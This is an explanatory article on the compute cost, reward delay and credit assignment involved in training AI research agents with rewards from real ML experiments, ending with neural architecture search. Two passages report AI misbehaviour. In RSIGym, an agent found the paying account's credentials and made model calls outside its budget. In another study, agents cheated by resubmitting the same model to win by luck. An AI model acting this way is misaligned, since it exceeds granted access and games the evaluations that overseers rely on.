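# Cost, delay and credit assignment when an AI research agent's reward requires running machine learning experiments

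## Rewards that come from running an experiment

An AI research agent is a language model inside a program that lets it write and run code and read the output. People build such agents to do machine learning research, such as finding a good method for a dataset or a faster way to train a model. Reinforcement learning is one way to make them better at it. The agent attempts a task, a grader gives the result a numerical score (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely.

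A grader can score an agent's work on many tasks almost immediately, but in machine learning research there is usually nothing to score until the agent's code has trained a model.

### One attempt at a Kaggle task

Kaggle is a website that hosts competitions to build predictive models and ranks entrants by score on a leaderboard. One old competition, Random Acts of Pizza, asks for a program that predicts which requests for free pizza on an internet forum succeeded. Here is an invented but ordinary example of an agent's attempt.

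The agent reads the task description and lists the files. It writes a script that counts the words in each request, fits a simple statistical model on four fifths of the labelled examples and prints the score on the remaining fifth. The script crashes because the test file lacks one of the columns. The agent fixes that, runs the script again and reads a score of 0.60. It then tries a small pretrained language model, waits while that model trains, and reads 0.66. Adding the hour of posting as an input barely changes the score. The agent writes its predictions for the unlabelled requests to a file and submits it to the grader, which checks the predictions against the hidden labels and returns one number.

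An episode is the whole attempt, from the first action to the reward. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and observations. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything so far in the episode. A terminal reward is one that arrives only at the end of the episode. The 0.60 and the 0.66 are observations, not rewards. The agent produced them with its own code on its own held-out data, and a bug in that code could make them wrong.

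For a maths problem, the reward is available as soon as the grader checks the model's answer against the known one. A programming task takes a little longer because the grader runs unit tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should), but these finish in seconds. By contrast, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that a single code execution on standard machine learning tasks takes nearly 200 seconds on average. One episode may contain dozens of these executions.

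### How a reward changes the policy

Training aims to raise the expected reward, $J$. Policy-gradient methods estimate which small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ would raise it fastest. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, give the standard formula, which in slightly different notation is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

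Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$, and $T$ is the number of actions in the episode. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of how much better the action did than some reference level. A positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it, with a larger magnitude producing a larger change. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many trajectories, because the result of any single one may be due to luck.

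The formula contains no derivative of the reward, so the experiment can be a black box, and nobody has to know how a Kaggle score depends on a line of code. However, all the information has to come from samples, and every sample here is an episode in which the agent runs experiments.

Three algorithms built on this formula come up again and again.

REINFORCE is the oldest and simplest of these methods. It runs the policy, uses the reward (usually minus a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards) as the advantage of every action in the trajectory, makes one update and discards the data. The gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy, so REINFORCE tends to need many episodes.

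Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes several updates from each batch of episodes. These updates can move the policy too far on old data, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between an action's current probability and its probability when it was sampled, and maximizes $\min(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A})$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good action has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. PPO normally also trains a second network to predict the expected reward from a given point, and computes advantages relative to that prediction.

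GRPO, group relative policy optimization, keeps the clipping and drops the second network. It runs the same task $N$ times and compares the attempts with one another:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The algorithm also penalizes the agent for drifting too far from a fixed reference model. Zhou and colleagues explain that the algorithm stays the same when an attempt is a whole trajectory, except that the update covers only the text the agent wrote, not the output it got back from the computer.

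Suppose four attempts at the pizza task earn 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.071, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. GRPO makes the best attempt more likely and the worst one less likely, and leaves the middle two alone.

Suppose the rewards are instead 0.699, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.701. The advantages are the same as before, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If a gap of 0.001 comes only from the random seed, that noise pushes the policy as strongly as a real difference did. This happens all the time when the grader trains models, but rarely when it grades maths.

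If all four attempts earn 0.70, every numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it. Every advantage is then zero, and apart from the drift penalty the group produces no update, although it used four episodes of computing. The same happens if all four attempts crash and earn nothing. Identical rewards are common when attempts are scored pass or fail. A policy that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will fail all four in a group with probability $0.9^4$, or about 66%. Tasks that the policy nearly always passes also waste groups, because all four attempts usually pass.

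### Cost, delay and credit assignment

These three difficulties have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Grouping them under "experiments are slow" hides these differences.

*Cost* is the total amount of computing. For one task in GRPO, it grows with $N \cdot T_{max} \cdot c_{exec}$ in Zhou and colleagues' notation, where $N$ is the number of attempts, $T_{max}$ is the maximum number of steps in each, and $c_{exec}$ is the computing needed to run the code once. A group of eight attempts, each with 20 steps of three minutes, takes eight machine-hours.

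*Delay* is the time until the reward arrives. Zhou and colleagues describe the product above as wall-clock cost, which is right if the attempts run one after another. On eight machines, the same group of attempts takes one hour but still uses eight machine-hours. Going below an hour is harder because the agent generally needs to see one result before it can decide what to try next, though some overlap is possible. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, gave agents four machines and tools for running experiments in the background. It found informally that they waited less and got through their budget of model calls about twice as fast, which saved time but not computing.

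Delay also affects which trajectories the policy learns from. On-policy training uses only trajectories that the current version of the policy produced. If experiments take hours, the training system can either wait for the results or keep updating the policy, in which case the results will belong to an older version when they arrive. Yang and colleagues found that continuing to update can also bias the policy towards programs that finish quickly.

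*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out how much each decision contributed to the reward. With a terminal reward, REINFORCE and GRPO use the same advantage for every action in a trajectory, so the sum in the formula becomes

$$\hat{A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

with a single number in front. Suppose the pizza attempt above was the best of its group. The update then makes the switch to a pretrained language model more likely, which is fine, but it also reinforces the script that crashed and the pointless hour-of-posting input. Over enough episodes this sorts itself out, since pointless inputs turn up in bad attempts about as often as in good ones and the pushes cancel. But "enough episodes" is exactly what the cost rules out.

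Yang and colleagues point out that a test-score reward also treats a program that trains a good model but saves its predictions in the wrong place the same as one that never loaded the data. They mostly had the agent write its entire solution in a single action. This shortens the trajectory to one step, but it is still hard to tell what caused a failure, because that action includes a choice of model, a choice of inputs and a few dozen lines of code, any of which could be at fault.

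Cost, delay and hard credit assignment don't always occur together. A long board game on a fast simulator makes credit assignment hard but involves almost no cost or delay. Choosing one learning rate for a month-long training run involves a huge cost and a long delay, but there is only one decision to credit. Shrinking an agent's datasets makes its episodes cheaper and quicker, but the agent still gets only one reward for the whole trajectory.

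### MLE-bench

Much of the work on training research agents uses MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions that Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) assembled at OpenAI. They screened 586 competitions by hand for relevance to current practice and kept those whose grading they could reproduce. They sorted these by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time: under two hours for 22 competitions (Low), two to ten hours for 38 (Medium), and more than ten hours for 15 (High).

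The 22 Low competitions form MLE-bench Lite. Lite has nearly a third of the full benchmark's tasks but under 5% of its data (158 GB against 3.3 TB), which makes it the natural choice for anyone who has to run the tasks thousands of times.

In the standard setup, an agent has 24 hours and one A10 GPU (a mid-range data-center chip) per competition, and it must submit a file of predictions. Kaggle often withholds its test labels, so Chan and colleagues usually made a new test set from the public training data. Human competitors on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. The agent has a tool that checks whether its file has a valid format but gives no score, so it can only learn about its progress during an episode from its own experiments.

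The grader places the final score on the leaderboard of the original human competition and awards a medal by Kaggle's thresholds, which depend on how many teams took part. With fewer than 250 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 40% and silver a place in the top 20%. With 250 to 999 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 100 and silver a place in the top 50. With 1,000 or more teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10% and silver a place in the top 5%. In all but the smallest competitions, gold goes to about ten teams, plus one more for every 500 extra teams in the larger ones.

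The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. This works for evaluation because the 75 competitions use different scoring metrics that can't be meaningfully averaged, but it is a coarse training reward. In a competition with 1,500 teams, rank 150 earns a bronze medal, while ranks 151 and 1,400 both earn nothing. If a group of four attempts all ranked between 151 and 1,400, they would get equal rewards and give GRPO no learning signal.

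The best agent in the original paper won medals in 16.9% of competitions. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a third-party leaderboard, listed a system at 77.78% in March 2026, and at 90.91% on the Low competitions. For an agent that strong, a medal-or-nothing reward on Lite would also fail, because every attempt in most groups would earn a medal.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The other recurring task is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants get eight H100 GPUs and must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. At 3.28, the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 1 in 27. The first entry, a 124-million-parameter copy of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, took 45 minutes to train. METR counted 82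 records between May 2024 and April 2026, by which time training took less than two minutes.

Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the project's rules as they stood in early 2025. Entrants may change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and nearly everything else, but not the stream of training and validation text. They must also submit enough repeated runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss is 3.28 or lower, because the final loss varies slightly between runs of the same code and a single run could reach the target by chance.

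METR had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026. The agents could score their code as often as they liked, and METR then re-ran the claimed improvements more than 40 times each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both logged steady progress, but none of it appeared in the re-runs. If those logged times had been used as rewards, training would have reinforced noise.

There is more than one way to turn a time into a score. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks out of the first 21 records. Each task starts the agent from one record's code and measures what fraction of the speedup to the next record it recovers:

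$$\text{FSR}_i = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}$$

where $t_i$ and $t_{i+1}$ are the times of the two human records and $t'_{i+1}$ is the agent's. Record 12 cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, so an agent that got to 6.1 minutes would score about 0.51. This gives credit for part of an improvement, which a medal does not. It is also touchy where the human gain was small. Record 21 saved about 3.5 seconds, and on that task one second of timing noise moves the score by 0.28.

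The speedrun has obvious limits as a stand-in for research on large models. In an earlier note on the record history, METR (2026) warned that changes that help at 124 million parameters may not matter above 100 billion. But some do carry over, such as the Muon optimizer, which was introduced in record 3 and later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

A run's finishing time reveals little about the decisions behind it, as an example from the same note shows. Station, an AI system from the company Dualverse AI, discovered that the compiled training code had been ignoring the attention window size setting, which human contributors had missed for months. Anyone who changed that setting along with something useful would have seen a faster run, but couldn't have known from the time alone that changing the window size had no effect.

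## What one episode costs and how many a budget buys

The product $N \cdot T_{max} \cdot c_{exec}$ covers the experiments for one task in one update. A training run repeats that for every task in every update, and it also pays for the text the agent writes and for grading. With $U$ updates, $B$ tasks per update and a price of $p$ dollars per machine-hour, the total is roughly

$$C = U \cdot B \cdot N\,(T \cdot c_{exec} \cdot p + c_{model} + c_{grade})$$

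where $T$ is the average number of steps in an attempt, $c_{exec}$ is the execution time of one step in hours, and $c_{model}$ and $c_{grade}$ are the costs per attempt of running the agent's language model and the grader. The formula leaves out the computing for the parameter updates themselves, which reinforcement learning needs on any task.

### The bill for 12,800 attempts

A run of 100 updates, each on 16 tasks with eight attempts per task, requires 12,800 attempts. Zhou and colleagues allowed 20 steps per attempt and measured an average of 196 seconds per execution on 60 MLE-bench tasks. At one execution per step, an attempt that uses all 20 steps takes about 65 minutes of execution, and the whole run would need about 14,000 GPU-hours. On their small synthetic tasks, executions averaged 14.3 seconds, which would reduce the total to about 1,020 GPU-hours. Earlier work often gave an agent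 up to 24 hours per task. If every attempt took that long, the run would need 307,200 GPU-hours, or 35 years on one GPU.

For a price, *AIProver* (2026), a paper on turning mathematical research into formal proofs, uses Amazon's on-demand list price for an H100 in September 2026, which was $6.88 an hour. *Follow the Winners* (2026), a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm, puts about 6,000 GPU-hours on A100s and H100s at $25,000 to $35,000, or roughly $4.20 to $5.80 an hour. At the higher price, and counting only execution:

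| Execution per attempt | Machine-hours for 12,800 attempts | Cost | Attempts for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps of 14.3 seconds | 1,020 | $7,000 | 18,300 |
| 20 steps of 196 seconds | 13,950 | $96,000 | 1,330 |
| 24 hours | 307,200 | $2.1 million | 60 |

With 24-hour attempts, $10,000 doesn't pay for half of one update.

These figures are rough because many attempts stop before step 20 and many Kaggle scripts run well on a cheaper GPU. The 196 seconds also comes from code that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote, and another agent could write slower code. $c_{exec}$ need not stay constant during training either, because the policy chooses what to run. If the agent learns that larger models score better, $c_{exec}$ will rise.

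Zhou and colleagues stopped each step at 90 seconds during training, which caps our 12,800 attempts at 6,400 machine-hours. They left any trajectory that exceeded the limit out of the update, so the policy learned nothing from those attempts, not even to avoid slow code, although they still used computing time.

### What the model and the grader add

Tokens can cost more than running the experiments. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. A 12-hour attempt by OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400 in API credits, and grading the result with a second language model cost another $66. The agent had a single A10 GPU. Even at the H100 price, 12 hours would cost only $83, so most of the money went on tokens. At $466 each, 12,800 attempts would cost about $6 million.

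The $400 is a poor estimate of anyone's $c_{model}$ during training, because a laboratory training its own model wouldn't pay API list prices and researchers elsewhere mostly train much smaller models than o1. But it does show that the term can be large. Starace and colleagues also made a cheaper version that grades only the code, without running it. They expected this to halve the $8,000 API bill for a pass over all 20 papers, and it cut grading to about $10 per paper.

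In materials science, by contrast, the experiments can cost more than the model calls. *MatHarness* (2026) describes an agent whose quantum-mechanical simulations used about 970 GPU-hours, while its model calls were worth at most a few tens of dollars. The dollar figure is uncertain because nobody kept a full count of tokens and some calls ran on flat-rate subscriptions, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about a hundred to change the conclusion.

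*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five recent papers, removed each paper's method from its code, and tested whether agents could beat the remaining baselines. Each run of the main agent, built on GPT-5, had one A100 GPU for up to 12 hours and at most $10 of API credits, enough for about 40 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens. The agent spent an average of $4.31 on the main part of each task. Here too the GPU could easily cost more than the credits, since a full 12 hours would come to $12 even at $1 an hour.

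That 100-to-1 ratio arises because the model rereads the whole history at each step before writing a little more. If each step adds $k$ tokens to the history, the model reads about $kT^2/2$ tokens over $T$ steps. The amount of reading therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, while execution cost grows linearly. Caching makes repeated text cheaper and summarizing shortens the history, but rereading is still a large expense in long episodes.

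### A budget the agent can see

Most of these costs are invisible to the agent, but *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets its agent see them. The agent works on a machine with no GPU and buys everything else as a service, including training runs, evaluations, and calls to other models. An authorization service checks the agent's remaining budget before each service call and records the cost afterwards. The agent can look up its balance at any time. When the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops. Because the agent doesn't reserve a GPU, it doesn't pay for one to sit idle while it thinks.

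Meng and colleagues gave each of six agents $500 per benchmark to improve a small open model on five benchmarks. They scored each agent by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed, averaged across the benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 did best, closing 48% for $1,910. Claude Opus 5.5 closed 45% for $2,084, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash closed 43% for $1,096. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol spent only $162 and closed 21%. Each agent's five runs took between 16 and 45 hours in total, including the final evaluations.

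Spending very little seems to have hurt results, but above about $1,100 spending and results have no clear relation. Meng and colleagues also doubled the budget to $1,000 for two agents on two benchmarks. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than 0.03, and the fourth fell by 0.06. They ran each combination only once, and no agent used up the larger budget, so the comparison is little evidence of how much more money would help an agent that was short of it.

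The budget did not cover the agent's own thinking, which Meng and colleagues paid for separately. In one run, Opus 5 found the credentials for the account that paid for it. It wrote scripts to check its budget balance before and after a request, saw no change, and began calling other models without drawing on its budget. It had made 15 successful requests, worth six cents, when the researchers stopped the run. If a reward had penalised recorded spending, training would have reinforced this behaviour.

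### Short experiments, and many of them

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got many results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by keeping each experiment short. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with the user instead of telling the truth).

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, then wrote a short paper proposing a new training method. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a GPU similar to the H100 but with more memory. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each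 benchmark, so failing to improve on one benchmark was enough to make the overall score zero. A method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in API calls, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore costs at most $960. Testing about 150 methods per problem, at half an hour each, takes 75 GPU-hours, or roughly $520 at the H100 price. Together, API calls and GPU time cost about $10 per method, excluding evaluation. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026), a news item, reports that an earlier Anthropic study used $18,000 of computing for 800 agent-hours, or $22.50 an hour. API calls alone therefore probably understate the cost of this kind of work.

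The best method for each problem closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten problems, that method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck.

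The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard.

This study did not update the agents' parameters. What they learned stayed in their notes and a shared forum, and the model retained none of it after the run ended. As rewards, 1,601 scores would be enough for about 12 updates of the training run in the table.

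Restricting an agent to short experiments also limits which problems it can work on. Chen and colleagues point out that some harmful behaviour may appear only when a model works by itself for days, and that observing it reliably could take many such runs. They worry that research on these problems will progress more slowly than research on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Delay that more machines can't remove

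In the example run, each update covers 128 attempts, and the next update needs the resulting policy. If an attempt takes 24 hours, 100 successive updates take at least 100 days. The run can reach that minimum with 128 machines, and adding more would not shorten it. If an attempt instead takes 20 steps of 196 seconds each, the minimum is four and a half days, and with steps of 14.3 seconds it is eight hours.

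A cheap project can still be slow. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent designed neural networks over about ten weeks. It used about 2,400 GPU-hours, worth about $16,500 at the H100 price, an average of fewer than 1.5 GPUs running at a time. Training and waiting in a queue for machines took up about 90% of the ten weeks, so an infinitely fast agent would have saved only about a week. Faster access to machines would have saved more, though nobody recorded how much of the 90% was queueing.

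An agent can also try to run several experiments at once within an episode. METR's agents waited less when they had tools for this, but the ResearchGym agent got worse. Its average score, as a fraction of the original paper's result, was 0.13 with these tools and 0.39 without them. On one task it started three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Garikaparthi and colleagues also describe a Claude Code agent that watched the log of a crashed job for eight hours. It noticed that the log had stopped changing and decided that the output must be delayed. (The comparison uses few runs per task, and scores varied enormously between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.)

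### Waiting for the slowest attempt, or learning from old ones

In synchronous training, the system collects all the attempts for an update, changes the policy, and only then starts the next batch. GRPO needs the mean and standard deviation of a group's rewards to compute any of its advantages, so seven finished attempts have to wait for the eighth, and the update has to wait for the slowest of all 128.

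This wait can be much longer than the average attempt. Suppose attempts last one hour on average, with independent durations that follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few very long ones). The expected duration of the longest of $n$ attempts is then

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

hours. For a group of eight this is 2.7 hours, and for 128 attempts it is 5.4 hours. With one machine per attempt, the machines would stand idle 82% of the time unless somebody found other work for them. Time limits make very long attempts impossible, so the real figure is probably better than this, but the minimum durations above are still too optimistic because they assume that every attempt takes the same time.

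Asynchronous training removes the wait. Machines start new attempts as soon as they are free, and the policy changes whenever enough results have come in. But an older version of the policy produced those results. With one update an hour, a 24-hour attempt is 24 updates out of date when its reward arrives. Zhou and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason to make experiments fast enough that training can wait for them.

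The mismatch matters because the policy-gradient formula takes an average over what the current policy would do. An old policy did different things in different proportions. In principle one can correct for this by multiplying each trajectory's contribution by

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The weight $w$ is above one for trajectories that the current policy is more likely to produce than the old one was. The correction is exact on average, provided the old policy could have produced everything the current one can, but the estimate quickly becomes very noisy because a few trajectories with large weights dominate the update. For a trajectory of 20 actions, the weight is 6.7 if each action is now 10% more probable and 0.12 if each is 10% less probable.

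Clipping in PPO and GRPO limits the damage from stale trajectories. However, some actions in a stale trajectory may contribute nothing to the update because the policy has already moved past the clipping limit on them, and the experiments still cost the same.

Even with clipping, the advantages still compare each attempt with others from the old policy. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate $q$, the GRPO advantage of a success is about $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which is 3 at a pass rate of 10% and 1 at 50%. If the policy improves from 10% to 50% while an experiment is running, an old success has three times the advantage of a new one, although success is no longer unusual.

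### How much a reward can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning on long tasks yields very little information per hour of computing. The basic calculation is easy to do for the example run. A pass-or-fail reward with pass rate $q$ carries on average

$$H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half the attempts pass, 0.47 bits when one in ten does, and 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does. So 12,800 rewards carry at most 12,800 bits, or 1.6 kilobytes. With 24-hour attempts, that is about 0.04 bits per machine-hour. With 20 steps of 14.3 seconds, it is about 12.6.

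Ordinary language-model training gets far more information from its data. At the speedrun's target loss of 3.28, each token of text still carries about 4.7 bits that the model failed to predict. By this measure, 12,800 rewards contain as much information as 2,700 tokens. This somewhat understates the information in rewards relative to text, because some of the unpredictability of text is noise that no model could learn, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

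One obvious reply is that a reward can have more than two values. A reward with six levels can carry up to 2.6 bits. A raw test score has many more possible values, but noise limits how many of them mean anything. If real differences between attempts have standard deviation $s$ and the noise has standard deviation $n$, both roughly bell-shaped, the score carries about

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{n^2}\right)$$

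bits. With real differences of 0.07 and noise of 0.01, that is 2.8 bits. When the noise is as large as the real differences, it is half a bit. Better scoring can therefore make each episode several times more informative, while cutting an episode from 24 hours to five minutes multiplies the number of episodes by 300.

A more serious objection is that counting bits ignores how useful they are. A language model that can already write a reasonable training script doesn't have to learn programming from its rewards. It may only need to learn which of its existing habits work, and it could learn much of that from a few thousand bits. How much is an empirical question that the calculation can't settle.

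An experiment also produces loss curves, error messages and results on individual examples, which contain much more information than the reward. Agents can use all of this during an episode. In a test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read one another's results, and the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they ran each version only once. But the standard update trains only on the text the agent wrote, weighted by the reward, so the policy doesn't learn to predict what the agent read.

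Shorter episodes would give more rewards per hour, and for some agents the later hours seem to add little. Starace and colleagues ran o1 for 36 hours on each of four papers, and its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw gains level off after about nine hours, and another 12 hours and $10 didn't help. If the last 11 hours of a 12-hour episode don't change the score, cutting them gives 12 times as many rewards for the same GPU time.

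One-hour episodes risk rewarding only what works within an hour. Human researchers working on the same PaperBench papers started slowly but overtook o1 after 24 hours. The models that plateaued also date from 2024 and 2025. In RSIGym, the two Claude agents worked for 24 to 37 hours over their five runs and got the two highest scores, while the three GPT agents stopped on their own after 9 to 12 hours and finished in the bottom half. Meng and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the extra time the Claude agents spent working out why their experiments had failed, but with one run per benchmark it is hard to separate the effect of time from that of ability.

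## Neural architecture search with real training runs as reward

Researchers used the results of machine learning experiments as rewards for reinforcement learning years before language-model agents existed. The first large example was neural architecture search, which two researchers at Google Brain introduced in 2016. A small network, the controller, designed other networks and received a reward based on their accuracy.

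The controller in this older work started with no knowledge of machine learning and had to learn everything from its rewards. Each reward took a real training run, so the controller's designers faced the same costs as people who train research agents today. Other researchers later measured how attempts to cut those costs had affected the rewards.

### One training run per reward

An architecture is the layout of a neural network, including the number of layers, what each layer computes, and which layers feed into which. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, searched for a good architecture for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny color images in ten classes. Their system repeated four steps:

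1. The controller writes an architecture as a sequence of choices. It is a recurrent network, which makes one choice at a time and takes its previous choices into account. For each layer, it picks the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide over the image) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also decides which earlier layers feed into this one.
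2. A GPU trains the resulting network from scratch on 45,000 images for 50 epochs (passes through the data).
3. The system tests the network on 5,000 held-out images, takes the highest accuracy from the last five epochs, and cubes it. The result is the reward $R$.
4. REINFORCE updates the controller.

Each update averages over eight networks. A network's advantage is $R - b$, where the baseline $b$ is a moving average of earlier results.

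Cubing the accuracy makes differences between good networks count for more. An improvement from 94% to 95% adds 0.027 to the reward, while one from 50% to 51% adds less than 0.008. Cubing also magnifies noise. With 5,000 test images, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so one run of each design can't reliably show which of two good designs is better if they differ by only that much.

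Credit assignment was as crude as it is for a research agent rewarded only at the end. A 15-layer network required 45 choices about filters and 105 yes-or-no choices about connections between layers, and all 150 choices got the same advantage.

To reduce the delay, Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller on 800 GPUs, with each copy training eight networks at a time. Each copy sent in its update when its own eight networks had finished, without waiting for the others. While those eight trained, the other copies typically sent in about 99 updates. The search trained 12,800 networks, so it made only 1,600 updates.

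*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that this search took 28 days. On 800 GPUs, that is 22,400 GPU-days, or 537,600 GPU-hours, an average of 42 for each of the 12,800 networks. The same number of attempts at 24 GPU-hours each would take 307,200 GPU-hours, though the GPUs of 2016 were far slower than an H100.

The best network had a test error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. The best comparable human design had an error of 3.74%, and a more refined version of it had 3.46%. Zoph and Le also tuned the learning rate and other training settings after the search, so the final figure isn't due to the controller alone.

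They ran a second search for a recurrent cell, the unit that a language model of that era applied at every word. The reward was $c/\text{perplexity}^2$, where $c$ is a constant and perplexity is the exponential of the loss (the speedrun's target loss of 3.28 is a perplexity of about 27). The controller tried about 15,000 of roughly $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible cells. The best one reached a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, which was 3.6 lower than the previous record. Random search over the same set of possible cells did worse, both on the best cell and on the average of the top ones.

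### Smaller networks, shorter training and shared weights

Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the search by having the controller design only two small parts of the network, called cells. One cell keeps the size of the image and the other halves it. A person then decided how many copies to stack. Because the cells work at any depth and image size, the researchers could search with small networks on CIFAR-10, then use the same cells to build larger networks for ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained the ImageNet networks from scratch. The largest of these networks, called NASNets, classified 82.7% of the images correctly, 1.2 percentage points more than the best published human design.

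They also trained each candidate for 20 epochs instead of 50. The search covered 20,000 candidates in four days on 500 GPUs, or about 2.4 GPU-hours per candidate. They then trained the top 250 to convergence to choose the best one, so the short runs only had to produce a good shortlist.

*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) went much further. Earlier searches trained each network for hours, recorded one number and threw the trained weights away. The paper's method, ENAS, keeps the weights in one large network that contains every candidate as a subnetwork. Candidates that apply the same filter at the same place share its weights.

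ENAS alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. It first makes one pass through the training data, updating the shared weights with a candidate sampled from the controller for each batch. It then freezes the weights and trains the controller with REINFORCE, typically for 2,000 steps. The reward is a candidate's accuracy on one batch of validation images, which takes a fraction of a second to compute and requires no separate training run. Over 310 passes, the controller takes about 620,000 steps, compared with 1,600 updates in the original search. At the end, ENAS samples several candidates, scores them with the shared weights and trains only the best one from scratch.

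| Method | Training per candidate | Hardware and time | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 50 epochs | 800 GPUs, 21–28 days | 16,800–22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet | 20 epochs | 500 GPUs, 4 days | 2,000 | 3.41% |
| ENAS, searching for cells | None before scoring | 1 GPU, 0.45 days | 0.45 | 3.54% |

The error rates and the range of 21 to 28 days come from Pham and colleagues. The three searches used different GPUs, so the compute ratios are approximate, but a saving of several thousandfold for almost the same error is still very large.

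The 0.45 days covers only a single search. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) argue that methods of this kind need several searches because the result depends heavily on the random seed. They cite a replication of ENAS that took six GPU-days to reach a similar error.

### Whether cheap scores rank candidates correctly

A search doesn't need accurate scores as long as better candidates get higher ones. Rank correlation measures how closely two evaluations agree on the order of the candidates. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

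Short training runs can rank networks fairly well. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compares search rewards with results after longer training for 40 networks that label the pixels of an image. The rank correlation was 0.90 for 20 random networks and 0.73 for 20 from a trained controller. With so few networks the difference may be chance, but a drop would be expected because a trained controller proposes mostly good networks, which are harder to rank. Rewards from short training may therefore become less reliable as the controller improves.

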